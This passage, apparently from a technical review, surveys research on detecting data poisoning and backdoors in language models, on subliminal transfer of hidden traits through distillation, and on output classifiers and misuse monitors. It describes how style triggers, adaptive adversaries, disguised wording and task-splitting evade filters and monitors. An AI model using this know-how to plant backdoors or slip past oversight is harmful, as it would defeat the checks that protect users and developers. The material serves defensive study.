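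The method depends on the poisoned examples forming a distinct group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a later attack in which the representations of poisoned and clean images overlapped. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. For most pairs of image categories, it found none of the poisoned images.

### Both methods on text

He and colleagues compared the two approaches on film reviews, offensive posts, news articles and question-answer pairs. They poisoned 20% of each data set and used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows the range of results across the four data sets.

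| Trigger | Word scores: detection rate | Word scores: false alarms | Spectral: detection rate | Spectral: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 0–4% | 31–49% | 33–50% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 0–25% | 23–35% | 23–35% |
| Sentence structure | 74–99.5% | 1–27% | 19–44% | 21–45% |

The spectral method did no better than removing examples at random. In all twelve tests, its detection rate was within about two percentage points of its false-alarm rate.

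The word scores did worst on the sentence-structure trigger in news articles. Adding the scores for grammatical patterns raised the detection rate from 74% to 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 32%. The model still learned the backdoor, which worked on 99.5% of triggered articles. The data set has 108,000 articles, so the filter missed more than 1,500 poisoned ones. Even a high detection rate gives no protection if the model can learn the trigger from the remaining examples.

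Word scores can also work when poisoning is rarer. With 1% of the question-answer pairs poisoned, they detected 99.6% of the poisoned examples, while a method that clusters representations detected 0.7%. But on film reviews at the same poisoning rate, they missed 17% of the poisoned examples and had a false-alarm rate of almost 19%. He and colleagues did not test writing styles as triggers, and they expect defenders to need new features as attacks change.

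### Tests on newer models

The spectral method is still common in research on models that write or summarize computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found that its usual settings were suboptimal in two thirds of their scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poisoning, the backdoor worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No setting was best in every scenario. The share of poisoned examples removed correlated only weakly with how well the backdoor worked after retraining, which is consistent with the result for news articles. Measuring the backdoor directly requires retraining the model for each setting, so the researchers propose a substitute measure that takes less computation.

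Better settings may not be enough when the trigger is subtle or few examples are poisoned. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), the training data had no explicit trigger, and the spectral method's F1 score peaked at 0.34, with 20% of the examples poisoned. Flagging every example at that poisoning rate would score 0.33. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found the method ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates.

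In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several defenses on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. They used four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, separate words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. In each case, they poisoned 10% of the training examples. One defense, ONION, removes words that a language model finds improbable in their context. With ONION in use, the style trigger still activated the backdoor 93% to 99% of the time. Style is spread over the whole sentence, so no single word stands out. ONION also failed against rare words on three of the four data sets.

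CUBE, a method that clusters internal representations, prevented the backdoor in all 16 tests. On the one data set with detailed results, it detected every poisoned example, but its F1 scores imply that it also removed 20% to 23% of the clean examples. Zhao and colleagues' own method scores each example by how training on it would change the model's output layer. On the same data set, it also detected every poisoned example and wrongly flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean ones. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, less than half as long as CUBE.

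The poisoned responses in the study were unusual in themselves. They all ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so a simple search for repeated endings could have found them. The study doesn't show how well either method works when only the pairing of prompt and response is unusual, so it doesn't contradict the limits of single-example filters.

Defenses did worse in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which used an emotional writing style as the trigger. The trigger worked 98% to 100% of the time despite ONION, and clustering also failed. ONION was more useful against triggers made of several separate words, reducing their success rate to between 2% and 50% on one data set. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) found that some style triggers make a text more probable than ordinary clean text, which is a general problem for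 filters that look for improbable text.

Afane and colleagues adapt the association score to triggers that fit their context, such as "fever". They train a small temporary model and measure how much its score for the target label drops when they delete a word. They average this drop over all examples that have the label and contain the word. "Fever" may affect the score for innocent reasons in any single example, but a trigger has an unusually strong and consistent effect across the data set. The researchers report that the method detects such triggers as well as conventional ones, and that it adds 19% to 32% to the training time. But it flags all words above a fixed percentile, so it will flag some in clean data too.

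### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning does not become harder as training data sets grow. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more data for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

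The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

A filter that removes a fixed percentage of the most suspicious documents is therefore a poor fit for this problem. However, 250 documents are more than enough for a check that looks at phrases and outcomes together. If two outcomes were equally common overall, and all 250 documents containing a phrase had the same one, the link would be significant even among 10⁷⁰ candidates. The difficulty is knowing which outcome to count in unlabeled text. In this experiment, the outcome was gibberish, which a filter on single documents could probably detect. The result shows how few documents a model needs to learn a trigger, but it doesn't show how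 many would get past a filter.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoning that makes a model favor one of two names without a trigger. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. It is unclear whether backdoors with triggers fade in the same way, because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger and so provide little direct training against the backdoor.

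### Why clean tests look normal

Developers normally judge a model by its average accuracy on test examples, and a backdoor hardly affects this number. Tran and colleagues found that backdoored networks classified 92% to 93% of clean test images correctly, the same as clean networks. In a study by He and colleagues, a model whose trigger worked every time was 92.5% accurate on film reviews, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on clean data.

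If no test example contains the trigger, the test provides no information about how the model behaves when the trigger is present. A few triggered examples would not help much either, because of the r/p bound. Misclassifying 10 triggered images in a test set of 10,000 would lower the network's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation due to chance alone (about 0.26 points at 92.5% accuracy).

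Poisoned test data can even make a backdoored model look better than a clean one. Le and colleagues tested models that summarize code, poisoning the same share of the training and test data. At 10% poisoning, the standard quality score was 17.7 for the clean model and about 26 for the backdoored ones, because the backdoored models gave the planted answers, which the test counted as correct. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned data set for testing could therefore choose a backdoored model over a clean one.

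### Recovering the trigger from the model

A defender who has only the finished model can try to find the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that models memorize some of their training data, often including the poisoned examples. Its scanner has the model generate text from an almost empty prompt under 510 different settings and collects strings that keep recurring. It then adds each candidate string to ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model gives the string little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates.

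This last step checks input and behavior together, and the first two make it practical by narrowing down the candidates. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that inserts security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either not among the collected strings or not among the ten best candidates.

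The scanner does not have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could train the model to respond only to the full phrase. They also tested mainly fixed phrases. Their final comparison used separate measures for fixed outputs and insecure code, and other kinds of misbehavior would need their own.

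Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model, which leaves the changes ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the token's typical internal representation x_k in the original base model and computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

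averaged over several weight matrices in one part of the model. The result measures how strongly the changes affect the processing of that token. Some tokens have high values after any fine-tuning, and the values for two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore expresses each value as the number of standard deviations above that token's average in comparisons between clean models. It then takes each token's highest score across the early layers.

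On two small models with about 350 million parameters, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The defender needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. Restoring the weights that the method examines left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so these weights help identify the trigger but don't make it work.

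The method fails against an adaptive adversary who keeps this statistic low during training. It identified the trigger in none of the eight models tested this way, while the backdoor kept working and clean accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still had the highest score in some part of each model, but not after the method combined the parts, and a defender would not know which part to trust. Some cryptographic constructions limit detection more firmly, though they build the backdoor directly into the weights instead of poisoning data.

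Triggers defined by meaning, such as any prompt that implies a certain year, are harder to recover because there is no fixed phrase to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer them from a model's internal representations when they already knew the harmful behavior. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

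## Training data that passes on a trait it never mentions

Training data can change a model's behavior without ever showing that behavior, whereas a poisoned data set contains the planted response even if every example looks ordinary. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates texts unrelated to owls, and a "student" model trained on those texts develops the same preference.

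This can happen without an adversary, because developers routinely train models on the output of other models (distillation), and the teacher model may have a trait that nobody has noticed.

### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues told the teacher in its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, that owls were its favorite animal. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded responses that contained anything else. They then trained the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favorite animal. According to the summary in Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained this way chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

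Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to math problems. In another experiment, the teacher was a model trained to behave badly across many topics. Its students learned this bad behavior from number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Reading the data does not reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that models in the original study could not identify the animal even when given hundreds or thousands of the examples.

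The student normally has to share the teacher's base model to learn the trait. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that a student with a different base does not. Later work found transfer between different models using text on a broad range of topics, but Gisler and colleagues point out that this text was still associated with the trait after filtering.

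### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

The argument is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. To reduce this difference, the student changes its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

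dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The topic of the text affects J, and so the size of the overlap, but it cannot make the student move away from the teacher. With a different base model, the expression would contain two different matrices and could have either sign.

The theorem covers one small training step toward a teacher whose weights have changed. It does not directly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. The theorem also does not guarantee that the trait shows up in the student's behavior.

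In practice, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most studies of open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, with a number called the rank limiting how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and none when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights in three models. Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not transfer the trait either, although it fitted the training data about as well as methods that did.

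The student's new preference can be conditional. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. The system prompt works like a trigger, so a developer who tests the student under a different prompt could see nothing unusual.

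### What the filter cannot see

A content filter judges each text alone, but the signal is in which tokens the teacher chose in a given context, compared with what the base model would have chosen. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, make this precise for teachers with a system prompt. Write p(·|x, s) for the distribution of the model's responses to a query x under a prompt s, and s* for the teacher's prompt. The average training loss under a prompt s is then

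L(s) = E[H(p(·|x, s*))] + E[D(p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s))]

where E is the average over queries, H the entropy and D the KL divergence. The first term does not depend on s. The second is zero for the teacher's own prompt and positive for prompts that lead to different responses. It compares two conditional distributions, and a filter that reads only the finished response knows neither of them.

Simple frequencies can shift too. Egan and colleagues asked a teacher with a preference for lions to continue lists of human names. Before an AI judge checked the lists for references to lions, "Lionel" had a frequency of 7.9% and "Leo" 6.0%, a shift that a count of names could have caught. The judge removed these names and kept only 5,590 of 24,857 lists, but the preference still passed to the student.

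The order of the numbers also matters. Hadley and Gultepe report that in the original study, shuffling the numbers within the teacher's responses destroyed the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so those counts alone could not have carried the trait. In this respect the data resemble the replayed packet delays.

Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that the signal can also come entirely from the choice of examples. They took an existing set of preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and selected the examples that best agreed with a chosen prompt. They altered none of the examples, and the selected ones appeared unrelated to the prompt. Hu and colleagues repeated this with 25,000 of 740,000 examples, using prompts that called for flattery or malice. Training on the selection strengthened the trait in all five models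 they tested. Four of these were not used in the selection, so this version does not require a shared base model.

### Three proposed mechanisms

Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of another. In their example, making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" more often, and training on its lists would make the student more likely to say "owl". Counting how often each number appears would be a good check if this were the whole explanation, but Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed to the student when they excluded entangled tokens from training.

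Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the places in a text where teachers with different preferences would have written different next tokens. Masking these tokens during training removes most of the effect. A divergence token can look ordinary, so finding one requires comparing it with what other teachers would have written after the same text.

Blank and colleagues studied how the student learns the trait using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activations. They computed the vector as the average difference between the model's activations with and without the cat-loving prompt. Removing it from the prompted teacher eliminated nearly all the transfer, while adding it to a model without the prompt produced data that passed on the trait. Training shifted the student's activations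 in a similar direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the acquired behavior.

They propose that the vector both makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the same vector, which also makes it talk about cats. The side effects on numbers differ between models, which would explain why a shared base matters. The theory also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the vector's success in steering the model had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the transfer.

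Hadley and Gultepe, however, found that the trait did not transfer reliably when they trained only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers and left the student's weights unchanged. It did transfer reliably when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. They mainly used different models from Blank and colleagues, so the steering account may hold for some models and not others.

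The researchers also added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened any link based on meaning, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. The result suggests that accidental connections in the weights matter, though they tried only one version of the test.

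Students may pick up a teacher's topic rather than its preference. Amjith and colleagues asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving one (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But students of teachers hostile to owls or the color crimson rarely named them as favorites.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

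Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They asked teachers with and without an animal-loving prompt to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed paraphrases with words related to the animal. These filters left the teacher little to vary except the wording. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

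In a second condition, the sentences insulted the teacher's favorite animal. For example, a teacher that loved dolphins had to paraphrase claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students chose the animal when their teacher had the prompt than when it didn't.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Contradictory sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
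| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

Merely mentioning dolphins was not enough to pass on the preference. Students trained on insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the original model, a difference well within chance. A softer tone is also an unlikely explanation. A second AI judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the accepted contradictory paraphrases. On manual inspection, seven of the rejected paraphrases for dolphins and two for eagles had softened or reversed the insult.

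The researchers did not have people check the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. They compared word frequencies without a formal test and found nothing notable. For instance, "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. All results are for one small model, GPT-4.1 nano.

### Summarizing a whole data set

If single texts reveal nothing, a monitor can look at the data set as a whole. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run each example through the student model before training and average its internal representations at the last token across examples. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while asking it questions, for example about its favorite leader, and use the answers to predict what training would do. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

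| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast is useful for the first two targets, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, so even these figures are probably optimistic. The method took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training. It needs questions about the suspected trait. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and normal data.

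Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in average activations on number lists. The average gradients, which describe how training would change the model, showed a signal when the teacher had a steering vector, but not when it had a prompt. Even then, the researchers had to know the correct vector to recognize the signal.

SALVE, Hu and colleagues' method, uses the loss formula above to search for the teacher's prompt. It first finds a string of numerical inputs that makes the data most probable under the untrained model. It then asks the model to put those inputs into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the versions that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt named the right animal, which most other prompt optimization methods never did.

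The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's actual prompt and 0.437 with the recovered ones. The recovered prompts accounted for about three quarters of the difference between the default and actual prompts. SALVE also worked on data that had barely changed a student, and small changes to the training procedure then made the trait appear. Data that seem harmless with one training method may therefore still carry the trait.

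When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. A short text may not express everything that training changes, and SALVE may find only the most prominent effect. The researchers tested the method only on data built to carry a trait.

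### Tracing the trait to individual examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior, so a developer could remove the worst examples. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that use gradients. The most elaborate, EK-FAC, approximates the score

g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q)

where g(z) is the gradient for a piece of training data z, g(q) is the gradient for answers that name the target animal, and the matrix H corrects for how sensitive the model is to each change. A high score means that training on z should make those answers more likely.

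They tested three models with three animals each. Each time, they ranked the data and trained separate students on the top and bottom tenths. They scored each ranking by the difference between these students, as a share of the effect of training on all the data. For individual tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30, usually lower than divergence tokens did. For whole examples, three of the nine results were indistinguishable from zero. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of all settings.

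The method worked best with a dog-loving teacher and a three-billion-parameter model, where the top tenth of the tokens had as much effect as the entire data set. When the teacher loved elephants instead, the method separated the data much less clearly on the same model, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation. One problem may be that influential tokens are scattered over many examples, so averaging over each example blurs the signal. The method also requires a student that already has the trait and a defender who knows what the trait is.

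### STIFLE: the direction that all updates share

STIFLE, which Egan and colleagues presented in October 2026, compares several data sets from the same teacher. The idea is that a trait influences everything the teacher writes, while the useful skills differ from task to task. The method fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each data set and records the weight update Δ_j, the difference between the weights after and before training. It then computes

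û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average update and S is the covariance matrix of the updates, which describes how they vary across data sets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the updates disagree.

Suppose the trait component of the updates has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and a skill component has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. The average update points mostly toward the skill. If the components are independent and at right angles, dividing each mean by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

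Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three main assumptions:

- Every data set passes on the trait in the same direction, and much more evenly than any skill.
- The strength of the trait is unrelated to how much a data set exercises a skill.
- The parts of the updates that are specific to one task roughly cancel in the average.

They measure unevenness as the variance divided by the squared average, which in the example is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill. If the skill component is at least as large as the trait, the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most the squared ratio of the trait's unevenness to the skill's, plus a small error. In the example, the squared ratio is (0.01/0.25)², or 0.16%.

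The experiments covered nine animals and ten tasks, including lists of numbers, names and minerals, computer code, and news summaries. For each task, the researchers computed the direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from that task's update. At some strength between zero and full removal, the preference disappeared while performance on the task held up, though they had no performance measure for code. Much larger changes along the same line made the model mention the animal even in answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?", so a developer can discover the trait without asking about animals. Still larger changes made the output incoherent.

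The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait, because each update had about 20 million numbers and only nine updates will practically always agree exactly along some direction. Egan and colleagues therefore describe STIFLE as a screening procedure whose result a person has to interpret. They report results only for teachers with a trait, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

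STIFLE can fail if the trait passes unevenly between data sets or if the tasks themselves depend on the trait. The researchers consider the first case mostly harmless, because such a trait would not appear reliably in the student. That argument is less reassuring for conditional traits such as backdoors, which they leave to future work. All tests used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same low-rank training.

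### What the checks require

Egan and colleagues write that SALVE, unlike all earlier defenses, does not require knowing the trait. The "weight lens" of Amjith and colleagues, which translates a student's weight changes into words, does not require this either. They report that it identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone.

| Check | Extra training | Data sets | Must the trait be known? |
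|---|---|---|---|
| Average representations | None | One | Yes |
| EK-FAC | One student | One | Yes |
| Divergence tokens | Teachers with other traits | One | Usually |
| SALVE | Numerical prompt only | One | No |
| Weight lens | One student | One | No |
| STIFLE | One student per data set | Several (nine in the tests) | No |

The extra runs take most of the compute in STIFLE, because the calculation needs only a nine-by-nine matrix. A developer who has just one data set from a teacher cannot use STIFLE. All these checks except divergence tokens need access to the student model's weights or internal activations, which most developers who train models through a company's online service don't have.

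Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced which data and testing each of those models directly. The tests don't require access to weights, but they find only the traits that the test questions cover.

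## Output classifiers: judging an answer alone, in its conversation or across accounts

Companies monitor the answers their models give to real users, usually with an output classifier, a second model that reads each answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. A classifier that sees only the answer is a marginal check, but the harm may depend on the prompt, on what the same user asked earlier, or on what other accounts are asking at the same time. Showing the classifier more of this context reveals more of these dependencies, but it usually takes more computing, and the company has to keep and compare more of what its users write.

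### The answer with its prompt

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version of this system checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another, which did not see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. A user can scatter a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless text, where the prompt classifier may not recognize it. The model can also answer in substitute words that look innocent without the prompt.

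Such disguises tend to make the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the loss varies, so the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage.

Substitute words work like the secret key in the exclusive-or example, except that the key is in the prompt, where a monitor can read it. (If two people agreed on a code elsewhere, as in text steganography, reading the prompt wouldn't help.) Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt, then reads the answer alongside the prompt in small batches while the model is still writing. It needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

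Anthropic had people attack both systems by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards, and an attack that worked on more than five questions counted as a serious vulnerability. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The new system uses about 50% more computation because a larger model now checks the answers.

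These counts are too small to be convincing on their own. The new system received about a quarter of all queries, so even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 finds would be on the new one about 25% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

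The new system also did better against the most serious attacks, those that worked on all eight questions. Testers found four such attacks on the old system, needing 27 hours on average to find one. They found only one on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

### Recovering the cost with a cascade

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so a company can save computation by screening them with a small classifier first. In Anthropic's cascade, a small model checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger model, which decides whether to block each one. The small model can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a check by the larger one.

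The first-stage model costs about a third as much to run as the second. If reading all traffic with the larger model costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of this. The actual system was 5.4 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier, but a more efficient second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of 3. The cascade also has a weak point. The second stage never sees what the first stage lets through, so the system can't detect more attacks than its cheapest part. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

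A later version replaces the first-stage model with an activation probe. While the guarded model writes an answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · ψ + b

where ψ is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. A high z means that the text looks harmful. Because the guarded model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

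A single odd token can produce a high score, so the system keeps a running average over recent tokens. If the average is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores with roughly equal weights. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, whose mistakes coincide more often.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares all four versions and shows how much computation each uses relative to the system with separate classifiers.

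| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that read the prompt and answer together. If these systems were as vulnerable as the old one, testers would find 8 or fewer only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone, although the guarded models, the questions and the rewards for testers also changed. Expert testers outside the reward program also used automated tools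 and considerable effort to find attacks on the cascade that worked across all the questions.

### The whole conversation

A prompt and its answer can be harmless together and still be one step in a harmful task. This matters particularly for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 artificial agent conversations to test how much a monitor gains from reading more of each conversation. In one part of the benchmark, the user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 smaller requests. In the other, someone has planted a malicious instruction in data that a tool returns.

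A monitor should also raise the alarm at the right time. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the overall goal. An alarm before the window may interrupt legitimate work, and one after it is too late to prevent the harm. The table shows results for one open model, Gemma 4, as the monitor, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

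| What the monitor does | Split tasks detected | First alarm in harm window | Planted instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Judges all messages together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything, judges the latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Extracts relevant quotes, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation instead of single messages raised the detection rate for split tasks from 78% to 96%. Many of the steps must have looked suspicious by themselves, since the single-message monitor already detected most of the tasks. The gain might be larger with steps that look entirely ordinary.

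The monitor that judged all messages together failed on planted instructions, even though it had more information than the single-message monitor. Each planted instruction appears both in runs where the agent obeys it and in runs where the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction alone scores both kinds of run highly. The two monitors that focused on the relation between the instruction and what the agent did next detected nearly every case.

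Timing was poor for split tasks. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Even the 50% in the table is optimistic, because the researchers chose the timing thresholds on the same conversations they used for evaluation. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing results by about 12 percentage points on average.

The monitors also flagged harm that never happened. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed them so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and tool outputs in the benchmark, so these rates may not carry over to real traffic.

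Longer context also takes more computing. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message will have processed a total of 1,830 messages by the 60th, unless it stores intermediate results.

### A user's most suspicious requests

A user can also spread a task over several conversations, and a monitor that judges each conversation separately will miss the connection between them. Checking the last few dozen requests from the same account can reveal it, but not when harmful requests are rare, because the harmless requests in between push the earlier harmful ones out of that window.

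In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) proposed a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent ones. A small classifier scores each request as it arrives. The buffer holds the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, and a language model reads them together to decide whether they belong to a harmful task.

Suppose 40 of a user's 400 requests are harmful. A window of the last 30 requests contains about three of them. Now suppose the small classifier gives high scores to half of the harmful requests (20) and a tenth of the harmless ones (36). The buffer holds 30 of these 56 requests, and about 11 of those 30 are harmful. This is enough to reveal a pattern, even though the classifier misses half of the harmful requests. If only 4 of the 400 requests are harmful, the buffer contains one or two of them.

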